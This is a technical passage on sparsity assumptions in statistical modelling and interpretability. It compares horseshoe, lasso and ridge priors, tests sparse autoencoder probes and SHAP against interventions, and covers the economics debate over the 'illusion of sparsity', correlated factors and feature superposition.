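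In a linear regression with ten correlated factors, the Dirichlet priors shrank inert effects more than the regularized horseshoe did, but they also shrank the weakest real effect more.

### Small weights can have a large influence

Arnstad and colleagues used the weights of the sparse abalone network with the Dirichlet horseshoe to identify influential inputs. They found the result consistent with the inputs' SHAP values, which are based on the Shapley values described earlier, but the match is only partial. The animal's height had some of the largest weights but ranked sixth of eight inputs by SHAP value. Shell mass ranked third, but they did not list it among the inputs with large weights.

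The size of a weight can be a misleading measure of influence because it depends on units. If a researcher records a length in metres instead of millimetres, the weight has to be 1,000 times larger to have the same influence. Rescaling the inputs to variance 1 solves this for the first layer, but hidden units can also be rescaled. In a ReLU network, dividing a unit's incoming weights and constant term by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged. A prior that shrinks only the incoming weights would favour the rescaled version, although the unit has the same influence in both.

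Small weights can also add up. If 100 inputs rise and fall together, 100 weights of 0.05 have the same combined effect on a unit as one weight of 5. A unit with large incoming weights, meanwhile, has no influence if later layers don't use its output. A researcher can therefore reasonably use weight size to choose what to try deleting, but has to measure influence by how much the model's output changes after the deletion.

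### How sparse autoencoders find features

These priors act during training, so they do not help a researcher explain an existing language model. That requires internal features to use as candidate factors. Single neurons are a poor choice because many respond to several unrelated concepts. A likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by encoding them as overlapping directions.

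A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a common design. Given an activation vector x, the encoder computes a value for each feature and the decoder rebuilds x from these values:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

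Training fits the matrices W and the vectors b by minimising the squared difference between x̂ and x. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. An alternative design replaces TopK with a penalty on the sum of the absolute feature values. In both designs, each feature has a decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when its value is 1.

The design relies on the idea that a large body of text covers many concepts while any one passage involves only a few. Researchers label a feature by looking for what its most strongly activating texts have in common, often with another language model's help. Early examples included features for Arabic text and citations in scientific papers. The labels can be too simple, and SAEs have other known failures, such as one feature absorbing part of another's role.

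### Sparsity of activations and sparsity of effects

The SAE's penalty on feature values resembles the lasso's penalty on regression coefficients, but it produces sparsity of activations, meaning that few features are active on any one input. A horseshoe prior in a regression on those features assumes sparsity of effects, meaning that few features influence the outcome across all inputs. A small example with four texts and four features shows that neither property implies the other.

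| Text | Sparse activations | Outcome | Dense activations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1, 2, 1, 3 | 2 |
| B | 0, 1, 0, 0 | −1 | 2, 1, 3, 1 | 4 |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 3, 1, 2, 2 | 6 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −2 | 1, 3, 2, 1 | 2 |
| **Effects** | 2, −1, 3, −2 | | 2, 0, 0, 0 | |

With no noise and no intercept, the effects in the bottom row are the only ones that fit the outcomes. On the left, each text activates one feature, but all four features have effects, so a horseshoe prior would be a poor choice. On the right, every text activates every feature, but only one has an effect. Therefore, even if an SAE rebuilds activations from a few features, that is no evidence that few features influence a behaviour.

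Sparse activations also make effects harder to estimate. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 texts, the noise has standard deviation 1, and each feature is either on or off. The standard error is 0.02 for a feature active on half of the texts and 0.10 for one active on 1%. With 32,768 candidates, the detection threshold is 4.56 standard errors, so the smallest detectable effect is about 0.09 for the common feature and about 0.46 for the rare one.

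Rescaling all factors to variance 1, as is usually advised, then makes the prior on the rare feature's effect per activation about five times wider than the prior for the common feature. This makes sense if rare features tend to have stronger effects, but the researcher should make that assumption deliberately.

### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a model's activations, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Sparse probing restricts the probe to a few neurons or SAE features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues ran a language model on labelled texts and passed the activations at the last token through an SAE. They ranked the features by how much their average value differed between texts with and without the concept, and trained a probe on the highest-ranked ones. They chose this method because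 they expected only a few features to encode each concept, which is an assumption that effects are sparse.

Like the selection rules that treat each factor separately, this ranking does not account for overlap, so two features that carry the same information would both score highly.

According to Peng and colleagues, the study covered 113 classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B. Probes on SAE features did no better than ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations, even when labels were scarce, noisy or unbalanced. Peng and colleagues also describe a 2025 test by Wu and colleagues on 500 concepts, in which four simple methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model directly, outperformed an SAE.

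Peng and colleagues suggest that SAE probes fall short because the reconstruction loses information. That cannot be the whole explanation, since a probe with few training examples might gain more from a convenient set of features than it loses from the missing information. The results with scarce labels are therefore more damaging to the sparsity assumption, which should help most in that setting if it is correct.

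The type of penalty may matter little for prediction. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes probes with a lasso penalty on SAE features and a ridge penalty on raw activations, and reports that changing the type of penalty made no observed difference to performance. The choice could still change which features a probe selects, as switching from the horseshoe to the horseshoe+ did in the rat gene data.

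Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results apply to concepts the researcher has already named. They think SAEs are more useful when she doesn't know which concepts to look for, such as when she asks what predicts how many readers click on a headline. This is closer to the problem of finding a few influential factors among many, and she can answer it with a list of labelled features even if a probe on raw activations predicts better.

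Such a list can be unstable. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a probe with a lasso penalty to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using 47,144 sentences and the 32,768 SAE features of one layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. The probe was right 76% of the time and gave nonzero weights to about 1,400 features, but which weights were exactly zero depended on the random seed of the fitting software. Only 116 of the selected features were active on at least 5% of the sentences, and a small neural network that used only these was almost as accurate, at 73.5%.

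### Testing SHAP scores against interventions

Xie and Al-Moubayed then asked whether the features that mattered to the probe also mattered to GPT-2. They computed SHAP values for the features and compared them with the effects of changing the features inside the model. The outcome was the model's score for "wonderful" as the next token minus its score for "awful".

For a linear probe, the SHAP value of feature j on a sentence has a simple form:

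φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the probe's weight, xⱼ is the feature's value and μⱼ is its average over 100 background sentences. A linear probe with a horseshoe prior would give scores of the same form with different weights, so the test is relevant to such priors too.

In the global test, Xie and Al-Moubayed steered the model by changing each of the 116 features in turn at the last token, adding a fixed amount proportional to the feature's typical value when active. They compared the effects with SHAP values averaged over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, the rank correlation between the size of the SHAP value and the size of the effect was 0.26, which remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The correlation for direction was −0.05. The probe's raw weights showed the opposite pattern, with correlations of 0.10 for size and 0.41 for direction. In ten repeats with random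 sets of 20 features, none of the 150 tests was significant after correction, though sets this small can reveal only strong associations.

The averaging probably explains the failure on direction. The average SHAP value is wⱼ times the difference between the feature's mean in the 2,000 sentences and its mean in the 100 background sentences. Both samples are drawn at random from the same data, so the sign of this difference is nearly random. The correlation for size may also be partly artificial, because features with large typical values tend to have larger average scores and also received a stronger push.

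In a local test, Xie and Al-Moubayed compared scores with ablation effects within each of 100 sentences. The candidates were the 20 features with the largest SHAP values on that sentence and the 20 with the largest global averages. The researchers ablated each feature by setting it to zero, which changes nothing if the feature is inactive, because its value is already zero. Local SHAP values reflect which features are active on the sentence, but global averages do not, so Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the comparison with active features only. The table gives the average rank correlations between scores and ablation effects.

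| Probe and comparison | Local, all candidates | Global, all candidates | Local, active only | Global, active only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, size | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Linear, direction | 0.14 | −0.16 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural network, size | 0.35 | −0.22 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Neural network, direction | 0.10 | −0.24 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

Local scores predicted effect sizes much better than global scores across all candidates. When only active features were compared, this advantage disappeared for the linear probe, and global scores predicted better for the neural network. The local scores had mainly separated active features from inactive ones, which a researcher can do by looking at the activations.

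The local scores' advantage in direction remained after the control, and Xie and Al-Moubayed treat it as real. But the local scores had correlations of only 0.09 to 0.14, and most of the gap comes from the global scores' negative correlations. For the linear probe, the signs of those global scores are nearly arbitrary. An active feature usually exceeds its own average, so its local score has the same sign as the probe's weight. Comparing local SHAP with the raw weights would show whether it adds anything.

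Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested whether SHAP scores could distinguish features whose activation had changed after an edit from randomly chosen ones, using 100 pairs of sentences for each of two edits. When they added a clause with a positive or negative word, the result was 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only such word in a sentence, it was 0.52, although GPT-2's output still moved in the expected direction in 77% of pairs. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. A simpler explanation is that, under the SHAP formula, a feature switched off by the deletion gets a score of −wⱼμⱼ, which is small if the feature is rarely active.

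Although these results come from one small, old model, one layer and one task, they are a reason not to treat agreement between attribution methods as confirmation. On the neural network probe, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, well above their agreement with the measured effects.

### From predictor to cause

A feature can enter a regression because it contributes to the model's output, because it responds to something in the text that affects the output by another route, or because it is correlated with a different feature that contributes to the output. When a researcher deletes random sentences from a context, she sets the factors herself, which rules out most explanations other than the first. She doesn't set the values of SAE features recorded on ordinary text, and a shrinkage prior cannot make up for this, because its posterior describes how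 well each feature predicts the outcome given the others in the regression.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used each feature's decoder direction and the model's output weights to predict which token the feature promotes. They tested these predictions by ablating 100 features in each of several layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. To ablate a feature, they set its value to zero and left the other features unchanged, which subtracts the value times the decoder direction from the model's activations. In 88–100% of comparisons, the predicted token's score changed more than when they removed another feature of similar size. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other features.

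Liu and Deng measured each feature on the text that activated it most, so the effects on ordinary text are probably smaller. Even so, their predictions did far better than the probe scores in the GPT-2 study. One likely reason is that the decoder direction describes what a feature adds to the model's computation, whereas a probe's weight depends only on when the feature is active.

Ablating one feature at a time can miss information that other features duplicate, just as deleting one sentence at a time can. A researcher could instead ablate random subsets of the features active on one input and fit a horseshoe regression to the results, much as ContextCite deletes sentences and fits a lasso. The coefficients would then estimate the effects of intervening on the features.

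Sparse activations help here because inactive features can be excluded as candidates. An average sentence in the GPT-2 study activated 23 of the 116 filtered features. With 23 candidates, the detection threshold is 2.5 standard errors, compared with 4.56 for all 32,768 features. If each ablation keeps each feature with probability 1/2, 400 ablations give a standard error of one tenth of the surrogate's residual standard deviation, so an effect of about a quarter of that deviation would reach the threshold.

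## When many small effects are real

Suppose all 100 factors in the invented case have an effect of 0.1, with 400 runs and noise of standard deviation 1 as before. Each effect is two standard errors from zero, below the detection threshold of about three. But the factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so together they contribute a variance of 100 × 0.1² = 1, as much as the noise. They therefore explain half of the variation in the outcome.

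If the researcher concludes that no factor matters and sets every effect to zero, the total squared error is 1.0. Least squares has an error of 0.25, the same as before, because its error depends only on the noise. Ridge does best with a prior variance of 0.01, the average squared effect. Its κ is then 1/(1 + 400 × 0.01) = 0.2, so it keeps 80% of every estimate. For each effect, shrinkage adds 0.0004 to the error and the remaining noise adds 0.0016, which gives a total of 0.20 over all the effects.

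The effects are hard to detect individually but easy to detect as a group. The researcher can divide each estimate by its standard error, square the results and add them up. If all 100 factors were inert, the sum would be about 100, with a standard deviation of 14. Here it is about 500. A few large effects can also produce a large sum, and the original case, with five, gives about 320. To distinguish the two cases, she can leave out the five largest estimates, which reduces the sum to about 90 in the original case but only to about 420 in the dense one.

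### Fixed and learned global scales

How much of this signal the horseshoe loses depends on whether the global scale τ can adapt. If the researcher fixes τ at 0.00263, the value for five expected factors, an estimate of 0.1 shrinks to 0.007, and the total error is 0.74, about three times that of least squares. The error falls to 0.53 with τ fixed at the value for 20 expected factors, and to 0.35 with the value for 50.

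The output can still look like a normal sparse result. With τ fixed at 0.00263, the rule that selects factors with κ below 0.5 picks about seven of the 100, but which seven it picks is due to chance. If the researcher repeated the experiment, the two lists of selected factors would share fewer than one factor on average. The selected effects would also look too large, with an average estimate of 0.14 even after shrinkage.

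If τ has a half-Cauchy prior with scale 0.00263, the posterior for τ centres near 0.075, almost 30 times the prior scale, and the effective number of nonzero effects, m_eff, rises from a prior median of 5 to about 62. The data can move τ this far because the half-Cauchy has a heavy tail. A half-normal prior with the same scale would keep τ below about 0.03.

| Method | Total squared error | Share of variance predicted in new runs |
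|---|---|---|
| All effects set to zero | 1.00 | 0% |
| Horseshoe, τ fixed at 0.00263 | 0.74 | 13% |
| Horseshoe, τ learned | 0.31 | 34% |
| Least squares | 0.25 | 38% |
| Ridge | 0.20 | 40% |

Learning τ recovers most of the signal, but the horseshoe still does worse than ridge and slightly worse than least squares. It now keeps 46% of an estimate of 0.05, 61% of an estimate of 0.1 and 88% of an estimate of 0.2. Since the true effects are all equal, the estimates differ only because of noise, and the horseshoe exaggerates these differences. The list of selected factors is also misleading, because about three-quarters of the factors pass the κ rule and the rest have exactly the same true effect.

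Real problems often lie between the two invented cases. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, whose study of economic data is described below, cite a 2019 analysis by Abadie and Kasy of regressions with uncorrelated predictors. In that analysis, methods that test each effect and drop the weak ones did well when the nonzero effects were clearly separated from zero, but ridge did better when the effects varied smoothly in size. When a few effects are large and many are small, a researcher could use a prior that gives every effect at least a minimum variance. A method called lava has this property, so it can leave large effects nearly unshrunk without removing all the small ones.

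### The illusion of sparsity

Economists have debated whether their own data support sparse models. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, used a spike-and-slab prior that lets the data choose between a few large effects and many small ones. In their notation, q is the probability that each of the k predictors has a nonzero effect, and σ²γ² is the variance of the Gaussian slab. The inclusion probability q has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. So does the share of variance that the predictors explain, which for predictors of variance 1 is

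R² = qkγ² / (qkγ² + 1)

For a given R², including more predictors makes each effect smaller. In the dense invented case, R² is 0.5 and k is 100, so qγ² has to be 0.01. The prior allows this with q = 1 and effects of about 0.1, or with q = 0.05 and effects of about 0.45. A method that selects variables without shrinking their coefficients can avoid overfitting only by dropping predictors, which rules out the first combination. Giannone and colleagues point out that such a method would produce sparsity almost by construction.

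They applied the prior to six well-known data sets:

- economic activity in the United States
- economic growth across countries
- the US equity premium, which is the extra return on shares over safe assets
- differences in returns between US stocks
- the decline in crime across US states
- court rulings on government seizures of private property

Only the crime data clearly favoured a small q. In the other five datasets, larger values were more probable, and the posterior usually spread over many models. The data determined the number of predictors and the amount of shrinkage fairly well, but were much less informative about which predictors to include. Giannone and colleagues report that their model predicted new data better than sparse models did in all six applications.

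The paper's title refers to an "illusion of sparsity", which arises when a researcher fits a sparse model and ignores the many other models that explain the data equally well. According to a 2018 summary on Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, economic data are usually not informative enough to justify picking a handful of predictors. This is weaker than the claim that most predictors have real effects. In an earlier version of the paper, Giannone and colleagues report that a clearer pattern of sparsity appeared only when the prior strongly favoured very small models.

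To test whether the method can recover the true number of effects, they simulated data with 200 observations and 100 correlated predictors, of which 5, 10 or all 100 had real effects. When the predictors explained 25% or 50% of the variance, the estimates of q were usually close to the truth. When they explained only 5%, the most common estimate was near zero even if all 100 effects were real, so weak signals can make dense effects look sparse. The lasso greatly overstated sparsity when all 100 effects were real, because it set to zero many small effects that mattered together.

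### A dispute about the prior

Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, argued that the prior pushes the results towards dense models. They reanalysed five of the six data sets and found that many included predictors had effects concentrated around zero. In the equity premium data, for example, two of the 16 predictors had inclusion probabilities of 46% and 44%, but when included their effects were about equally likely to be positive or negative. Including a predictor with a tiny effect fits the data about as well as leaving it out, so a predictor with almost no effect can have a high inclusion probability.

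They then added two predictors of pure noise to each data set. An ideal method would nearly always exclude them.

| Data set | Inclusion probabilities of the two noise predictors |
|---|---|
| Crime | 1.6% and 3.9% |
| US economic activity | 12.2% and 21.1% |
| Property rulings | 20.0% and 18.7% |
| Economic growth | 56.1% and 55.2% |
| Equity premium | 71.0% and 48.4% |

The high inclusion probabilities for noise in the last two rows don't prove that the prior is biased. If most predictors in a data set have real effects, the model estimates a high q and applies it to any new predictor. For example, if the fit to the dense invented case gave q = 0.9, a new factor whose estimate was exactly zero would still have an inclusion probability of 79%. A figure near 50% may also mean that the data contain little information, since the uniform prior on q gives every predictor a 50% chance of inclusion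 beforehand.

The equity premium result is harder to defend. One noise predictor had the third-highest inclusion probability of all 18 predictors, so both the ranking and the probabilities were unreliable. The data have only 68 observations, and Fava and Lopes tried only one pair of noise predictors per data set.

Their strongest evidence comes from replacing the Gaussian slab with a heavier-tailed Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which often made the results much sparser. In the property data, the number of predictors with inclusion probabilities above 50% fell from 106 to 30, out of 138. In the data on US economic activity, only seven of 130 remained above 50%. However, Giannone and colleagues had tried a slab that mixed two Gaussians with different variances, and they report results similar to their original ones. They had also acknowledged that their method could perform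 poorly if the assumed distribution of nonzero effects was wrong.

Fava and Lopes tested both slabs on simulated data with 68 observations and 16 predictors, three of which had real effects. Both slabs identified the three correctly when there was little noise and failed when there was a lot. The Student-t slab included fewer irrelevant predictors but missed one of the three real effects more often. These results therefore don't settle how many effects are real in the economic data.

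Fava and Lopes agree that researchers should not just assume sparsity, and they write that their results don't contradict the original conclusion. The dispute mainly shows that the number of nonzero effects is hard to estimate when effects can be arbitrarily small. Predictive accuracy and the sizes of the effects are less sensitive to this problem. Assuming sparsity can also help prediction even when the assumption is false. *Combining Shrinkage and Sparsity in Conjugate Vector Autoregressive Models* (2020) argues that adding sparsity to a shrinkage prior can improve forecasts of the US economy, even though earlier studies found mixed evidence that the effects are sparse.

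### A readable model of an agent's decisions

Lasso and ridge can also perform about equally well when the outcome concerns an AI system. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies when an AI agent should use extra computation on a decision, for example by simulating several possible actions and comparing how they turn out. The extra computation sometimes makes the agent's result worse. The paper's method, DIAL, runs the agent from the same state with and without the extra computation and records which gives the better result. It then fits a logistic regression with a lasso penalty that uses features of the state, such as the number of steps taken so far, to predict whether the extra computation will help.

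To test whether the lasso penalty was necessary, they expanded the candidate set to about 30 features and replaced the penalty with alternatives. The agent answered questions from Wikipedia (HotpotQA), shopped on a simulated website (WebShop) or crafted items in a game-like environment (Plancraft). The table shows its average success rate over three random seeds.

| Penalty | HotpotQA | WebShop | Plancraft | Nonzero weights |
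|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 94.8% | 42.7% | 27.2% | 5–7 |
| Ridge | 94.3% | 41.3% | 26.3% | 30 |
| None | 94.0% | 36.2% | 27.8% | 30 |
| None, using only the three most informative features | 95.0% | 38.5% | 26.3% | 3 |

The gaps between lasso and ridge are small compared with the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of about 6 points on WebShop. Li and colleagues prefer the lasso because its result is easier to read. The lasso selects a handful of features, and the sign of each weight shows whether a higher value makes extra computation more or less likely to help. Ridge gives every feature a nonzero weight, so a reader can rank the features but gets no clear list of which ones matter.

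That is a reasonable argument for using the lasso, but the results don't show that only five to seven features matter. If the other weights were small but real, the two methods could still have similar success rates. The success rate is also a coarse measure, because a small change in the predicted probability affects it only if it changes the decision to use extra computation. Nonzero weights can be misleading too. On Plancraft, the lasso kept five features, but in the main experiments the agent succeeded more often (29.8%) when it never used the extra computation.

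### Guessing the effects instead of assuming sparsity

When data are scarce, a researcher can also use outside knowledge to guess the effects themselves. This helps even if all the effects are real. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, give the expected squared error for a Gaussian prior that is not centred on zero. If the prior mean differs from the true effect by δ, the error for one effect is

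(σ⁴δ² + nσ²τ⁴) / (σ² + nτ²)²

where τ is the standard deviation of the prior and the factors are uncorrelated with variance 1. For the dense invented case, a prior centred on zero with τ = 0.1 gives the ridge error of 0.20 in total. If the researcher correctly guesses that the effects are positive and centres the prior on 0.05 with τ = 0.05, the total falls to 0.125. If she gets the sign wrong and centres it on −0.05 with the same τ, the total rises to 0.63. A wider prior, with τ = 0.15, would limit the damage from the wrong guess to 0.225, still better than least squares.

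Zou and Liu used two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to supply the prior means and standard deviations for small regression problems. They gave the models the names and descriptions of the predictors but no data. The resulting priors predicted clearly better than the best prior centred on zero on one of the four main benchmarks and marginally better on two, but increased the average error on the fourth. On 18 further data sets chosen by a fixed rule, they improved predictions on six and worsened them on four.

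The clear improvement was on New York house sales, where the prediction error with 20 observations was 5.8% lower than with the best prior centred on zero. This advantage disappeared by 100 observations. The sales took place after the models were trained, so the models could not have memorised them, though they may have learned which features usually raise house prices.

Averaging 20 guesses was no more accurate than using one, because the errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rephrased questions and different models. The models' 95% intervals were also unreliable, containing anywhere from 10% to 100% of the true coefficients. In a test with random coefficients, where the guesses were bound to be poor, letting the data set the width of the prior reduced the harm they did about fourfold.

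The study also tested a horseshoe prior on a diabetes data set with ten predictors and 20 observations. Its prediction error was about 0.95, compared with 0.99 for a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1. Zou and Liu attribute this to the true effects being sparse. But on a separate set of splits, a Gaussian prior with a single scale learned from the data had an error of 0.85, compared with 0.97 for the fixed Gaussian. The fixed prior was probably too wide, so almost any extra shrinkage would have helped.

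Automatic relevance determination, which learns a separate scale for each coefficient, also did worse on the diabetes data than a single learned scale, with an error of 0.89. Across the benchmarks, the 90% intervals from priors with separate scales contained at most 38% of the coefficients, compared with 59–83% for the single learned scale. These problems have at most ten predictors, so they provide little evidence about experiments with hundreds of candidates. They do show that a sparse prior outperforming a badly scaled Gaussian is not enough to establish that the effects are sparse.

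### Checking the sparsity assumption

A researcher can start by giving τ a half-Cauchy prior, which lets τ rise, and comparing the posteriors for τ and m_eff with their priors. In the invented dense case, the increase in m_eff from 5 to 62 is a clear warning that the effects may not be sparse. Even with τ fixed at 0.00263, m_eff rises to about 15, compared with about 8 in the original sparse case. If the posterior for τ is almost the same as the prior, the data provide little information about sparsity, and the apparent number of active factors comes mainly from the researcher's guess.

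This check misses effects that are far below one standard error. If all 100 effects were 0.02, they would explain about 4% of the variance, but the sum of the squared standardised estimates would rise only from 100 to 116, an increase of about one standard deviation, so the posterior for τ could easily stay low. Zhai and Ročková found that τ can also track the number of strong effects and be largely unaffected by the weak ones.

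Next, the researcher can refit the model with different guesses for the number of influential factors, p₀, such as 5, 20 and 50. If m_eff or the selected factors change a lot, the conclusion depends on the guess. She should also try fixed values of τ, because under a heavy-tailed prior the data can outweigh p₀ and hide its influence. In the dense invented case, predictions improve steadily as the fixed τ increases. But results that don't change with p₀ are not evidence of sparsity. The half-Cauchy prior gives nearly the same dense answer for all three guesses, because the data determine τ well.

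A more direct test is to fit the horseshoe and ridge to the same runs and compare their prediction errors on new runs. The researcher can also fit the R2-D2 prior, which divides the explained variance among the factors, and try both even and uneven divisions. Dividing 50% of the variance evenly among 100 factors implies effects of about 0.1, so this version behaves much like the best ridge prior in the dense case. In that case, the horseshoe with a learned τ has a squared prediction error of 1.31, compared with 1.20 for ridge, and 100 new runs would usually be enough to detect the difference.

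ContextCite's lasso predicted new ablations better than least squares, but least squares fails when there are few runs, whether or not the effects are sparse. A comparison with a well-tuned ridge would be a better test of sparsity. If lasso and ridge predicted equally well, that would not settle whether the effects are sparse, because it can happen when the signal is weak, when a few large effects dominate the predictions, or when correlated factors can substitute for one another. A sparse model can also predict best and still leave out many small effects.

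To interpret these results, the researcher can simulate new outcomes from known effects, using the factor settings from the real experiment and about the same explained variance as in the real data. In some simulations a few effects are large, in others many are small, and in others the sizes decline gradually. She then runs the full analysis, including the selection of factors, on each simulated data set. If many small effects and a few large ones produce similar results, the experiment can't tell them apart. The number of selected factors alone would be a poor guide in the invented case, since the κ rule with a fixed τ selects about seven factors when all 100 effects are real and about four when only five are.

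A simulation can only test the patterns the researcher thinks to include. An analysis that works on simulated data may still fail if the real outcomes depend on interactions or have occasional extreme values. Repeating the selection on random subsets of the real runs requires fewer assumptions, although the estimates from each subset have larger standard errors.

The same checks apply to interactions. In the UK AI Security Institute's study of unsanctioned behaviour, 734 interactions between values could vary independently. If their estimates were uncorrelated and every true interaction equalled one standard error, only about two estimates would exceed the detection threshold of 3.8. But the sum of the squared standardised estimates would be about 1,468, which is 19 standard deviations above the 734 expected if there were no interactions. A ridge prior on the interactions could therefore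 improve predictions noticeably even if a horseshoe prior detected almost none of them.

If the effects turn out to be dense, a researcher can still learn about groups of factors. In the invented case, the effects of any 20 factors add up to 2.0, with a standard error of 0.22, so the total is about nine standard errors from zero. She needs to choose the groups before looking at the estimates. Positive and negative effects can cancel out in a group's total, but not in the variance the group explains. For a language model, she could report how much of the variation in an output comes from the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the user's message, without claiming to know which individual sentences matter.

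## When factors are correlated or representations are entangled

A sparse prior can mislead even when only one effect is real, if another factor nearly always changes with it. Suppose two on-off factors each appear in half of 400 runs and have a correlation of 0.99. They then differ in only two runs, one with the first factor alone and one with the second alone. With noise of standard deviation 1 and both factors rescaled to variance 1, the standard error of each effect is

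σ / √(n(1 − ρ²)) = 1/√(400 × 0.0199) = 0.354

where ρ is the correlation. Uncorrelated factors would have a standard error of 0.05. The sum of the two effects still has a standard error of 0.050, because the 398 runs in which the factors agree measure it directly. Their difference has a standard error of 0.707, because only two runs provide any information about it.

### How the posterior splits

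Suppose the first factor has an effect of 0.5, the second has none, and the least-squares estimates happen to equal these values. The table shows the results of applying each method to this pair with its earlier settings.

| Method | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Ridge | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Lasso | 0.35 | 0 |
| Horseshoe (posterior mean) | 0.36 | 0.13 |

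Ridge divides the effect almost equally between the two factors, because for a given sum its penalty is smallest when the two effects are equal. The lasso assigns the effect to the first factor alone, and its estimates don't show that the second would explain the data nearly as well.

The horseshoe means of 0.36 and 0.13 are a very unlikely pair of values under the posterior. With τ = 0.00263, about 97% of the probability lies in two separate peaks. In one, the first effect is about 0.5 and the second is close to zero, and in the other the values are swapped. Piironen and Vehtari describe such peaks as a direct consequence of the sparsity assumption, which favours solutions where only one of a group of correlated factors has an effect. The slab of the regularized horseshoe doesn't remove these peaks.

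The data favour the correct peak by only e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, so the posterior gives the first factor a probability of 73% and the second 27%. If the researcher repeated the experiment, the posterior would favour the wrong factor about 24% of the time.

Both 95% intervals include zero, running from just below zero to about 0.59 for the first factor and 0.57 for the second. If we checked each interval separately, we would therefore report neither factor. Yet the probability that both effects are near zero is negligible, because their sum is ten standard errors from zero.

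The rule that selects factors with κ below 0.5 has a similar weakness. It would probably select the first factor here, but if ten factors were nearly interchangeable, each would get roughly a tenth of the probability and the rule would select none of them. Fan and colleagues note that Piironen and Vehtari found that this rule fails when many factors are correlated.

Correlated genes caused peaks of the same form in the ovarian cancer data. For each of the three leading genes, most posterior samples were near zero and a minority were far from zero.

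A Gaussian prior avoids the separate peaks but still gives misleading intervals for single factors. *Bayesian version of Does model averaging make sense?* (Vehtari, 2017) analysed 200 simulated counts of sage grouse with four habitat measures, two of which had real effects. All four 95% intervals included zero, but the joint posterior did not, and the four measures together predicted far better than a model without them. Projection predictive selection then chose the two real factors and estimated their effects at 15.2 and 6.8, compared with true values of 15.2 and 6.3.

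This success depended on the truth being sparse. The four habitat measures add up to almost exactly one, so subtracting any constant from all four effects and adding it to the intercept hardly changes the predictions. The full posterior means are roughly the true values shifted this way by about 8. If the four shifted effects had been the true ones, the data would have looked nearly the same, and the projection would probably have chosen the same two factors.

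### The same effect in a different basis

Whether effects are sparse also depends on how the researcher describes the system. Suppose a model's layer has 100 neurons with uncorrelated activations of variance 1, and an outcome depends on a single direction in the layer with an effect of 1.0. If the direction gives every neuron the same weight, each weight is 0.1, because the squares of the weights have to add up to one. The outcome is then

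y = 1.0 × (0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂ + … + 0.1x₁₀₀) + noise

A regression on 100 neurons gives each neuron an effect of 0.1. If the researcher instead uses as factors the direction that weights all the neurons equally and 99 directions at right angles to it, the first has an effect of 1.0 and the others have effects of zero.

With 400 runs, the direction's effect is 20 standard errors from zero, and a horseshoe would shrink it by only about 0.005. The regression on neurons is the dense case from earlier, in which a horseshoe with a small fixed τ removes most of the signal. Ridge gives the same predictions in both descriptions because a rotation does not change the sum of the squared effects. Predictions from the lasso and the horseshoe depend on the description, since both methods favour solutions that line up with the chosen axes.

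A researcher who uses a sparse prior therefore assumes that few of the candidate factors matter and that these factors are the right units. The second assumption is easier to defend for documents or instructions, which a person can add or remove one at a time, than for neurons.

### More features than neurons

If a layer had no more features than neurons, and the features were at right angles, a rotation could in principle give each feature its own axis. Superposition makes this impossible. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store the values of many features in a layer with fewer dimensions and then recover them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, write the layer's activations as

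h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

where fᵢ is the value of feature i, wᵢ is its direction and d is the number of features. When d exceeds the number of dimensions m, some directions have to overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up part of the others, which researchers call interference.

The simplest case stores two features in one dimension, with directions +1 and −1, so the activation is f₁ − f₂. If neither feature is ever negative, ReLU recovers f₁ exactly from the activation whenever f₂ is zero, and f₂ from the negated activation whenever f₁ is zero. Errors occur only when both features are active, which happens in one case in 10,000 if each is independently active 1% of the time. The toy networks used the same principle to store more features than they had dimensions when the features were rarely active.

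A linear formula can't exploit this. For two independent features in one dimension, it explains at most half the variance of each. More generally, if d features are uncorrelated and equally variable, a linear readout from m neurons explains on average at most m/d of a feature's variance. With 1,000 features in 100 neurons, the limit is 10%, and collecting more runs doesn't raise it.

In this situation, a regression on neurons usually needs nonzero coefficients on many neurons even when the outcome depends on only one feature, because each feature's direction is spread across many neurons. Interference also adds noise that more data can't remove, though the toy calculation probably exaggerates this problem for real models. In the 113 classification tasks described earlier, probes on raw activations did as well as probes on SAE features, so many named concepts are evidently easy to read from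 the activations with a linear formula.

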